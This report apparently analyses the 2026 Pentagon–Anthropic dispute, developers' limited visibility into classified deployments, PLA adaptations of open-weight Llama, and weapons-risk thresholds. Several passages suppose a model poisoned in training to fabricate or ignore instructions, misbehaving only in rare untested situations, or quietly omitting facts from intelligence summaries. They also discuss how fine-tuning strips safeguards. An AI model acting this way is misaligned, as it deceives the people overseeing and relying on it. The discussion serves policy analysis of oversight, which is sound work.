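She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Her order restored Anthropic's eligibility for government work and lifted the ban on contractors that dealt with the company. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, for which the company had offered little argument.

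### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit had sided with the Pentagon once before, on April 8, when a three-judge panel declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. In the order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges traced the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term. MeriTalk reports that they gave less weight to the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company than to keeping judges from managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during a war.

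At the hearing on May 19, the two judges who would form the majority asked mostly about uncertainty. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao, who called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions fit every advanced language model, including those of the companies that replaced Anthropic, so they can justify excluding one supplier only if something else makes that supplier less predictable than the rest.

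Katsas, in an opinion that Rao joined, found that extra element in how Anthropic trains and restricts its models. The company trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and has blocked it from tasks such as making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The court noted that the company's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The dispute over a military operation abroad then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended". Katsas held that this gave "ample support" for finding a risk that the 2018 law covers.

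Judge Lin described the same events in less alarming terms. One of the refusals concerned the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which in 2025 was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record indicated that the agency was unhappy with the result. The Pentagon identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the operation. Both judges could rely on the same facts because Katsas asked whether the Pentagon's worry had a basis, while Lin looked for evidence of a plan to interfere.

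Anthropic told the appeals court that it has no hidden means of switching Claude off. The majority replied that the company still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old models "trapped in amber" forever. Lin's answer in August was that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to deploy it. It is uncertain how much such testing would catch, and this is probably the strongest part of the majority's reasoning.

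The majority was also much more lenient toward the Pentagon on less intrusive measures. Hegseth could have reviewed each contractor's uses of Claude and allowed the harmless ones to continue. The court accepted that he preferred "a clean break" to the delay and expense of a review. That preference is sensible for a busy official, but if convenience is enough to meet the requirement, it will seldom restrain anyone.

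The court held that any error in the notice given to Anthropic was harmless. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting documents on March 19, the company responded, and Hegseth declined to change his mind on June 3. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic had failed to persuade him, it could not show that an earlier chance would have helped. Lin had refused to assume the same about the designation in her case, because an official may be harder to persuade once he has publicly committed himself to a decision.

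The two courts disagreed most sharply about speech, partly because they described the speech differently. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, "not based on the company's support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology". This is very likely correct, since Anthropic had supported regulation for years without trouble. But Lin's finding was narrower and concerned Anthropic's more recent public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations, which Michael's memo explicitly counted against the company. Even if the Pentagon did not punish Anthropic's views on regulation, it could still have punished that criticism.

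The courts also reviewed different acts. The president's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings look much more like punishment than removing one product from military systems does. A judge who considered only the removal would more naturally see it as a purchasing decision.

### What counts as manipulating a product

The outcome in Washington depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress wrote the 2018 law against hostile states and other bad actors, and that the word therefore implies ill intent. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, describes how the majority and the dissent each read the word.

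The majority took the word in a neutral sense, to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and read "deny" in its plain sense, as declining to grant or allow something. On this reading, a supplier is a risk if it may control how its product works in a way that withholds some function from the government. Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

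The text gives this reading some support. Congress put "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" but not before "extract data" or "manipulate", which suggests it did not mean to require malice for those acts. It also wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent relied on the company that the word keeps. In a list that begins with sabotage, she argued, "otherwise manipulate" should mean something of the same kind, namely intentionally subversive acts that someone carries out by deception. She found the same purpose in the law's legislative history, which concerned "nefarious actors". In her view the law does not reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a widely available summary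 of the case, has her arguing that Anthropic did fit the definition, which is the opposite of her position.)

If a company sells the Pentagon mapping software licensed for 500 users and the program locks out the 501st, the company is controlling how its product operates and refusing to allow a function the government wants. Under the majority's definitions, it has manipulated the software to deny its use. Henderson made the same point about Anthropic. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce terms the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses a certainty of manipulation, not merely a risk.

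The majority could reply that the other requirements might protect the mapping company, since no official could plausibly find that excluding it was necessary for national security. But the court deferred to the Pentagon on necessity and on alternatives, so the definition is the main limit on the power, and the majority's definition excludes very little. Henderson's reading therefore seems better, though the phrase "any person" makes it hard to confine the law to hostile outsiders.

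Frazier (2026) makes a related criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words described different threats. He concedes that legislative history cannot settle a case by itself.

The majority's reading could also apply to a developer's safety framework. The court listed Claude's refusal to help make weapons of mass destruction among the restrictions Anthropic builds into the model, and capability thresholds are meant to trigger safeguards of this kind. Under the court's definitions, a safeguard that withholds dangerous help from a government user also denies a function. The court did not hold that such a safeguard would be enough for an exclusion, and the Pentagon acted because of the contract dispute. But a company that refused to remove a biological weapons filter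 from a military model could not rely on its good motives for protection.

### After the rulings

After the two rulings, the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar its contractors from using Anthropic for Pentagon work. Because Lin set aside the other measures, civilian agencies may buy from Anthropic and defense contractors may deal with it commercially.

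The Justice Department had already conceded some of this. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the department told Lin's court the § 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or from using it under a general license to write software for a military system. Those statements concerned the designation that Lin later set aside, so they may not describe how the Pentagon will apply the exclusion that survived.

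Henderson warned that the ruling would matter most for Anthropic's replacement, which must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". OpenAI and Google had signed their classified agreements before September, so the ruling cannot have influenced their terms. But it affects what would happen if either company later insisted on a limit that the Pentagon wanted to remove.

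On October 13, 2026, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which a three-judge panel had decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three reversals are weak evidence without a count of the petitions the court denied, but they include challenges to executive power that, like Anthropic's, divided the panel or drew wide attention. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20. The government has appealed Lin's March injunction to a different appeals court, which put that case on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

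## What a supplier can see and stop in classified use

The two courts disagreed about whether Anthropic was a danger to the Pentagon, but both had to consider how much control a developer keeps over a model after handing it to the military. This also matters for safety frameworks and usage policies, because a company can enforce limits on its model's use only if it can find out how people use it.

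### From delivery to use

The most detailed public account is in the August 2026 order of the Northern District of California. The facts come largely from evidence that Anthropic submitted. The government had a strong interest in disproving them and did not dispute them, so they are probably accurate. They describe Claude Gov, and other developers' arrangements may differ. A deployment goes roughly like this:

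1. Anthropic trains a model and delivers it to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. Apart from answering questions, its part in the deployment ends there.
2. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test the model before anyone uses it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baseline results and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.
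3. Military staff use the model, often inside another company's software. Anthropic cannot read their prompts. The model is static, meaning that it does not change with use, and Anthropic cannot reach it to alter it or shut it down.
4. When the Pentagon wants a newer model, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, because it cannot patch a language model as it would ordinary software. The replacement goes through the same tests.

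The commercial version of Claude works very differently. Anthropic protects it in several ways, and only some of them carry over to Claude Gov.

| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic trains the model, and the effects remain after delivery |
| Monitoring | Safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens | A safeguard records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores |
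| Blocking | Safeguards can sometimes intervene | None |
| Usage policy | The standard policy | Fewer restrictions, and only the contract enforces them |

Suppose an analyst on a secret network asks Claude Gov to build profiles of thousands of Americans, which Anthropic's terms forbid. The model might refuse because of its training. If it doesn't, a safeguard may record a high risk score, but nothing interrupts the work and Anthropic receives no alert. The company would find out only if someone at the Pentagon or a contractor told it, and by then it could do little except complain, end the contract or sue. On the commercial service, a similar request could trigger a safeguard during the conversation.

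The order therefore treats the usage policy for Pentagon work as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic's customer had promised to follow the company's two bans, but Anthropic had no way to check whether it did.

### The influence that remains

Anthropic can still shape each new version through training. On a podcast in March, Emil Michael worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" in this way, for instance by training it to make things up on purpose or to ignore instructions (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

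The D.C. Circuit accepted a milder version of this fear, noting that the Pentagon cannot keep an old model forever. An old model falls behind those of rivals, so the military eventually has to accept another one from its supplier or switch suppliers.

How useful this influence is depends on what the tests can catch. They should catch an ordinary decline in quality, because testers would see worse answers on familiar tasks. They would be much less likely to catch a model that misbehaves only in one rare situation, unless a tester happened to try that situation. According to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), Justice Department lawyers argued that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate them as it would hardware.

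Training is a crude way to enforce a usage policy. Anthropic has to decide what the model should refuse long before an operation, and the refusal then applies to every user of that version, whatever their reasons. The model also has only the text it is given, so it may be able to recognize a request for a nerve agent recipe, but it can hardly tell whether a person will check a target before anyone fires.

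### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. Two people with knowledge of the matter told Axios that the military used Claude during the operation as well as in preparing for it (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). Axios could not establish what Claude did, though the military had previously used it to analyze satellite images and intelligence. No Americans died in the raid, but Cuba and Venezuela said that dozens of their soldiers and security personnel were killed.

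Claude was then the only advanced AI model available on classified networks, and the Pentagon accessed it mainly through Palantir, the data analysis company that runs the Maven system. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, told Mathews, "It's our stack that runs the LLMs [large language models]" (*Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’*, 2026).

The two sides disagree about what happened next. A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its software in the raid, in a way that implied it might disapprove. Michael said Anthropic put the question to Palantir, which told the Pentagon. He said he imagined a guardrail or refusal leaving soldiers at risk in the next operation, and took the problem to Hegseth. He called it a "whoa moment" for the leadership, who realized how dependent they were on one supplier.

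Anthropic denied this account. Its spokesperson told Axios that the company had not discussed the use of Claude for specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners such as Palantir "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". On February 26, Amodei said the company had never raised objections to particular military operations.

Both accounts could describe the same conversation, in which an Anthropic executive asked Palantir a question that seemed routine to the executive but alarmed the people who heard about it. The court record does not establish whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the morality or legality of the raid, or something else. Michael's memo called the use "clearly permitted" under Anthropic's contract with the contractor, so the Pentagon's complaint was that Anthropic had asked about it.

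If the Pentagon's version is right, it also supports the technical account, because a company that could watch its model at work would not need to ask a contractor whether the military had used it. Axios reported, citing one source, that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with its usage policy. Anthropic could not see how the military used the model, so that confidence can only have come from what partners and officials told the company.

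Michael has since given an example of the kind of phone call he objected to, in a podcast interview transcribed by CDR Salamander (2026) in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*. He said he had asked Anthropic's leaders about a Chinese hypersonic missile that the military had two minutes to shoot down, and that they answered, "call me". He said Anthropic later denied this, but that 20 people in the room had heard it. He also objected to about 25 pages of restrictions in the contracts he had inherited, which he said included a ban on using AI for battlefield management.

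Michael's example is a good argument against a contract that requires permission in an emergency, but Claude would have answered or refused as it did in testing, whether or not anyone at Anthropic picked up the phone. The soldiers would have been waiting for legal permission, which the Pentagon could have solved with a clause for emergencies, without needing one that allowed every lawful use.

### Claude in the Iran war

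The US-Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, 2026, the day after the government broke with Anthropic. The Pentagon kept using Claude during the six-month phase-out. In early March, Ma reported that the military was still relying on Anthropic while AI helped it quickly identify possible targets. Claude apparently continued to work, which fits the court's finding that Anthropic cannot switch off a delivered model. Claude's continued operation is weak evidence about what a hostile supplier might do, since Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon through the transition.

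Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Palantir's Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026), Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time.

On the war's first day, a missile struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that it killed at least 165 civilians, while Stewart and Zengerle (2026) cite Iranian officials who said it killed more than 175 children and teachers. The research group Airwars recorded the names and ages of the dead, including more than 100 schoolchildren, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

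Two US officials told The Intercept that a military investigation had reached a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible for the strike on an Iranian elementary school, which contradicted Trump (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). According to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school*, officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, produced the strike coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that still counted the school as part of a neighboring military base. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions.

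The military has said much less publicly. In May, a US commander said the investigation was nearly finished but "complex" because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base. This is hard to reconcile with the reported finding that the data linking the school to the base was out of date. AP (2026) reported in July that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress complained that they still had not received the investigators' report, which had reportedly been submitted in April. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by November 26, according to Newsweek.

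Nobody has publicly established what part AI played in the strike. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in it.

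The reported data error is enough to explain the wrong coordinates without any AI, since officers working by hand from the same database could have picked the same building. But AI may have made the error less likely to be caught, if software produced targets faster than people could check them. Palantir's statement does not rule this out, because a system can pass on bad data quickly without malfunctioning.

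The court's findings make Amodei's statement credible, since he had no prompts or records to look at. For the same reason, his assurance about the human decision is less informative. He could know what the contract and military policy required, but not how long anyone looked at the Minab target before approving it.

Better visibility would probably not have exposed a breach of Anthropic's terms, either. If a person approved the strike, it was not fully autonomous, and it did not involve surveillance of Americans. But the company would have learned how its model performs when the data is wrong and the users are in a hurry, which a developer would want to know before training the next version.

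### What this means for capability thresholds

Much of a safety framework still works when the customer is a military with secret networks. Before delivering a model, a developer can test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. Any refusals trained into the model are delivered with it, unless the contract requires the developer to remove them. Secrecy affects the promises that apply after delivery.

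With Claude Gov, Anthropic cannot follow its own recommendation to detect and act on usage policy violations. This is probably less of a problem for weapons, because the weapons thresholds behind that recommendation are mainly about terrorists and criminals, and cleared analysts on a guarded network are much less likely to misuse a model. However, a state could itself want the weapon.

It does not help with the threshold for sabotage, because there the danger comes from the model. If a version of Claude Gov began to leave inconvenient facts out of its intelligence summaries, that would be among the most important evidence Anthropic could have for its Risk Reports. But an analyst might not notice the omissions, and even if one did, Anthropic would depend on the Pentagon to pass the news on. The company could honestly report that the model seemed safe without knowing about the omissions.

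Rules that require developers to report serious accidents have the same weakness, because developers can't report accidents they never hear about. Months after Minab, members of Congress were still asking for the investigation, even though they have more power over the Pentagon than any supplier does.

### Could cleared staff or built-in safeguards help?

OpenAI says it will have security-cleared staff involved in its classified work and will run its own safeguards there. If that works as described, secrecy does not inevitably keep a developer from seeing how its models are used, and what it can see depends partly on the arrangement it accepts. Claude Gov supports the same conclusion, because its monitoring safeguard already records risk scores, and the Pentagon and Anthropic could have agreed to have someone with a clearance review them.

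There are limits to what cleared staff can do, though. An engineer who learns of a misuse on a secret network cannot simply describe it to colleagues without clearance, who may include the people deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Employees may also have little say over what they see. Techdirt quotes a partial transcript, reviewed by CNBC, of a staff meeting in March at which Sam Altman mentioned the Iran strike and the Venezuela operation and told employees, "You don't get to weigh in on that." He was talking about military decisions, and an employee might still be able to report a breach of contract, but doing so will often mean questioning an operation.

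Contractors can see more than the developer can. Karp said that, to his knowledge, the Pentagon was not using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and had no plans to. He was better placed to know than Amodei because he headed the company whose software ran Claude. But he also had large Pentagon contracts to protect and favors giving the department "wide license" to use these products, so his statement is a poor substitute for a record that others can check.

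The Pentagon has good reasons to resist giving suppliers more visibility. The prompts that officers write before a raid could reveal it, and a supplier that receives them becomes another target for spies. A safeguard that can block use could also malfunction during a battle, which is what Michael feared after the Maduro operation.

These objections are strong against live monitoring and blocking, but much weaker against later review. A small cleared team could look at a sample of high-scoring prompts some weeks later, inside the Pentagon's own network, and tell the developer only what kind of problem it found. This would not delay the officer with two minutes to stop a missile. After Minab, such a team could have checked whether Claude had handled the target data, without giving Anthropic any veto over strikes.

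The Pentagon would have to agree to a review team, and the Maduro episode does not suggest that it would. A supplier that wants to keep its contract now has reason not to ask about operations, and the team would last only as long as the Pentagon gave it access.

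## Open-weight models in military research

The Pentagon had to bargain with Anthropic because it could not get Claude any other way. A military can use an open-weight model without the developer's involvement, because anyone can download the model's trained parameters (its weights) and run them. Meta has released its Llama models this way, and researchers linked to China's armed forces adapted them for military work.

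Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits using the model for activities that risk death or injury, such as "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and anything subject to US arms export rules. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* makes the policy for that version part of the license, so breaking the policy also breaks the license. Meta's ban on military use resembles the one OpenAI dropped in January 2024, but OpenAI ran its models on its own servers and could close a customer's account.

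### ChatBIT

In 2024, six researchers described a military chatbot called ChatBIT in a Chinese defense journal. Two worked at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the others at two Beijing universities. The paper drew little notice abroad until Reuters covered it on November 1 in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024).

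Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted a language model to help with open-source intelligence, which analysts gather from public material. In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, they write that existing models made up too much to be usable for this. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects online and used them to fine-tune, or further train, a Llama model with 13 billion parameters.

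The researchers then compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another chatbot derived from Llama, on questions of military knowledge. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. Both measures count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. An answer that puts an air base in the wrong province can share nearly every word with the correct one, so these scores only weakly support the paper's conclusion that ChatBIT is more accurate and reliable.

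*PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) also describes examples from the ChatBIT paper. In one, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got it wrong. However, the researchers chose the examples themselves.

Reuters reported that ChatBIT outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's GPT-4. Cheung's account shows that the 90 percent figure is a claim about Vicuna, which ChatBIT beat on a narrow test of military questions. That result is little evidence of how ChatBIT would compare with GPT-4 on anything else, though the Reuters wording makes it sound close to the best systems of its day.

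The accounts also disagree about the base model. Reuters names Llama 2 but dates it to February 2023, when Meta published the first Llama. The paper's abstract gives only "LLaMA-13B", so the researchers probably used the first version, which Meta released for research and non-commercial use. The Llama 2 policy may therefore not have applied, but Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorized.

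Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens (pieces of words) used to train most models. Her comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, because the base model had already trained on about a trillion tokens and fine-tuning only has to adjust what it learned. Still, she had reason to ask what new abilities such a small dataset could add.

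Fine-tuning can also be very cheap. Cheung describes one popular method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains small additions to it. Suppose one layer of a model is a grid of 5,000 by 5,000 numbers, or 25 million. The method adds two thin grids, one 5,000 by 8 and one 8 by 5,000, and multiplies them together to get a correction to the full grid. A team then trains only 80,000 numbers for that layer, about 0.3 percent of the original.

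### Papers, purchases and fielded systems

A research paper shows that people built and tested something, usually under conditions they chose. A fielded system is one that a unit relies on in its daily work. A purchase falls somewhere between the two, because an army can buy software that its soldiers never use.

ChatBIT's developers did not say whether anyone had put it into service, and Fortune (2024) also found it unclear whether anyone was using it. Cheung reads the paper as arguing that the model is ready for deployment, but that is the developers' opinion of their own work.

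Cheung found other Chinese projects built on Llama by a state aircraft maker (AVIC), an arms manufacturer (NORINCO) and a police force. The table lists them with two American projects that Meta or its partners announced.

| Project | Model | Task | Stage on the public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT, Academy of Military Science and two universities | Llama, 13 billion parameters | Answering military questions | Paper with tests |
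| AVIC researchers | Llama 2 | Choosing settings to jam enemy radar in air combat | Computer simulation |
| NORINCO researchers | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | Directing simulated troops in training exercises | Paper |
| Police in Yueqing, Zhejiang province | Llama-based models | Summarizing reports and classifying incidents | Under study |
| US Army support command, with Meta | Llama | Speeding up routine repairs | Pilot project |
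| Lockheed Martin | Llama | Writing code and analyzing data | Part of the company's own tools |

The AVIC project is the closest to combat. Llama set the overall jamming strategy, and a second program, which learned by trial and error, made the moment-to-moment adjustments. The combination raised the simulation's score for successful jamming by about 25 to 31 percent. It is unknown how much of that gain would hold against a real radar, whose operators also change tactics.

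The best evidence that the PLA has done more than publish papers comes from *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report for the threat intelligence company Recorded Future. Haver concludes that the PLA has designed intelligence systems based on generative AI and has "likely procured" such AI for intelligence work. The report also concludes that the PLA and China's defense industry have "very likely" built tools on both proprietary and open models, including foreign ones. The hedged wording suggests that these conclusions rest partly on inference, but a purchase would be a stronger sign of interest than a paper.

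This work has continued, and researchers may have grown more careful about describing it. Li, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *一种面向特定信息领域的大模型命名实体识别方法*, present a way to extract the names of people, organizations and places from text. Two of them work for a body under China's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The Chinese title mentions only a "specific information domain", but the English title is *A Method for Named Entity Recognition in Military Intelligence Domain*. They fine-tuned a small general-purpose model and let it look up expert knowledge, and concluded that an effective system costs little to build. The paper alone does not show that the military has deployed such a system.

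Chinese researchers also need Llama less than they did in 2023. In a 2024 statement quoted by Fortune, Meta said that Chinese companies were releasing open models as fast as American ones or faster, and that the role of one "outdated" Llama model was irrelevant. By August 2026, Fortune (2026) described open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot as "uncomfortably close to the American frontier". A PLA team choosing a base model today could probably find a better Chinese one, to which an American license would not apply. A Chinese developer could ban military use in its own license, but it seems unlikely to enforce the ban against the PLA.

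### Meta's exceptions for the United States and its allies

On November 4, 2024, three days after the Reuters report on ChatBIT, Meta opened Llama to US defense and national security agencies and their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) names fourteen partner companies, including Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Oracle was already using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI was fine-tuning it for planning operations and finding adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meta can hardly have arranged all this in three days, so the report probably did not cause the change, though it may have affected the timing of the announcement.

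NDTV describes the change as an exception to the policy and reports that it also covered Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025, Meta added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union (Kaplan, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, 2025). It would consider more countries "in consultation with the US government". This allowed European armed forces to use Llama, but the only military project Kaplan describes in any detail is the US Army pilot.

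The ban stayed in place for everyone else. Meta's 2025 *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* still forbids military, warfare and espionage uses, and forbids users from removing the model's safety measures. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a government agency whose planned use the policy prohibits can write to Meta, which decides case by case.

Neither announcement lists a military use that remains off limits for the favored governments. Both make each country responsible for using AI ethically and in accordance with international law. Meta therefore asked less of governments than Anthropic, which kept two specific bans, and Meta had no way to check whether governments complied. Kaplan counts this as an advantage, because governments can fine-tune Llama on secret data, host it on classified networks and run it on devices in the field without sending anything through an outside provider.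 Lockheed Martin (2024) similarly emphasizes that its tool processes data securely on its own premises.

As a safeguard against autonomous weapons, OpenAI relies on keeping its models off devices in the field, but an army that has downloaded an open-weight model can put it on any device with enough memory.

If Claude's weights had been open, the Pentagon would also have worried much less about what Anthropic might train into future versions, because it could have kept using and modifying a downloaded copy for as long as it liked, as it can with Llama.

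### Why the license did not stop the PLA

A company can enforce a license only if it finds out that someone has broken it. Meta cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or what the model produces unless they choose to share it. ChatBIT became publicly known because its developers published a paper, and a military that wanted to keep such work secret could choose not to publish.

Even if Meta had complete proof, declaring the license void would leave the files on the PLA's computers, working exactly as before. Asking websites to stop distributing the model would not affect copies already made. Meta could sue, but a Chinese court would be very unlikely to order the PLA to delete its software, and an American judgment would have no practical effect in Beijing. Cheung calls the restrictions "paper tigers", and RSIS (2025) makes the same point about Llama 3, since users can modify a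 released model for purposes its developer never intended.

The license probably did affect people who obey licenses. A US defense contractor has lawyers, American assets and a reputation to protect, so it had good reason to wait for Meta's permission. Until November 2024, the ban therefore mainly restricted the armed forces Meta was willing to help and hardly affected the one it wanted to exclude. This is a decent argument for the exceptions, regardless of one's view of military AI.

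Some US politicians wanted the government to intervene instead. According to Fortune, Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, saw the ChatBIT story as evidence that the United States needed export controls. Export controls are more powerful than a license because a government can punish a company for publishing weights. But they would have to apply before publication, and they would not cover weights that Chinese companies publish. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, doubted that anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar".

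### Safety frameworks before and after release

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can respond to a new danger by adding a filter or withdrawing the model. For an open-weight model, its only chance to apply its safety framework is just before release. If researchers discover a month later that a little fine-tuning makes the model far more dangerous, the developer can warn users and improve the next version, but it cannot recall the copies they have already downloaded. Pomfret and Pang note that the Biden administration named the removal of a model's safeguards as a substantial security risk in an October 2023 order.

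In October 2026 Meta published the weights of a large model for coding and other long tasks. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model received extra safety training because open weights carry risks of their own, and it "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". Meta put detailed test results in the model's documentation but released the weights before publishing the full evaluation report, which it promised for later.

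Meta's framework addresses "the most severe risks". Answering questions about foreign laboratories or extracting names from news reports can help an army but is not a severe risk of this kind, so a model can pass every test and still suit a military intelligence office. The 13-billion-parameter model behind ChatBIT would almost certainly have passed the tests.

A framework can still keep a dangerous model from a foreign military if the developer decides not to publish it. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary for security and performance reasons. Those reasons may have little to do with foreign militaries, but the PLA cannot download Muse Wonder and would have to steal it.

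### How much the closed models' lead matters

Defenders of the companies' approach can reply that open weights matter little as long as the strongest models remain closed. The Pentagon's behavior supports this argument. From November 2024 it had permission to use Llama, a free model it could have run on its own computers, yet it came to rely on Claude. It evidently thought the better model was worth dealing with a difficult supplier.

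The lead probably matters most in contests where a slightly better model wins, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems. OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for this ability. An army with last year's open model would be at a real disadvantage in such contests.

But the gap is now probably a matter of months, and open models keep improving. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that fits on a single high-end graphics processor. It scored 76 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese open model of similar size, scored 77 percent. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and still runs on two desktop computers.

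Meta also released Muse Glimmer without the old restrictions, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that does not limit how people use the software. Saini (2026), in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, quotes Amanda Brock, head of the industry group OpenUK, calling this "markedly different from Llama" because it has no commercial restrictions. The license by itself does not forbid military use by anyone, including the PLA.

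Many military tasks, such as translating documents, summarizing reports, planning supplies and repairing vehicles, do not need the strongest model. Cheung found that PLA experts prioritize small models that can run near the front line on limited computing power. For such work, an adequate model that runs offline and is fully under its user's control may be better than a stronger one on someone else's servers. The closed models' lead therefore limits foreign militaries mainly on the hardest tasks.

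An agreement between states would at least apply to the army that uses a model, wherever the model came from. In September 2024, Lieutenant General He Lei, a former deputy director of the Academy of Military Science, called on the United Nations to restrict AI in warfare. Cheung sees this as contradicting what the PLA was doing, but a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover ChatBIT, which answers questions. Broader restrictions might cover the radar-jamming program, but inspectors would then face the same difficulty as with nuclear command software, which nobody can see from outside.

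## State biological and chemical weapons programs

Company thresholds and treaties overlap most on weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Almost every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Both treaties ban developing these weapons by any means, so a member state that used a language model to design a nerve agent for its army would violate the Chemical Weapons Convention.

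### Whom the thresholds describe

The companies define these thresholds partly by the kind of person a model could help. The table gives the wording used by Anthropic and OpenAI and in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The industry calls the extra ability a model gives someone "uplift".

| Threshold | What the model can do | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | People "with basic technical backgrounds" |
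| Anthropic, novel weapons | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now holds back new weapons | "A well-resourced team" |
| OpenAI, High | Give meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Novices with basic relevant training |
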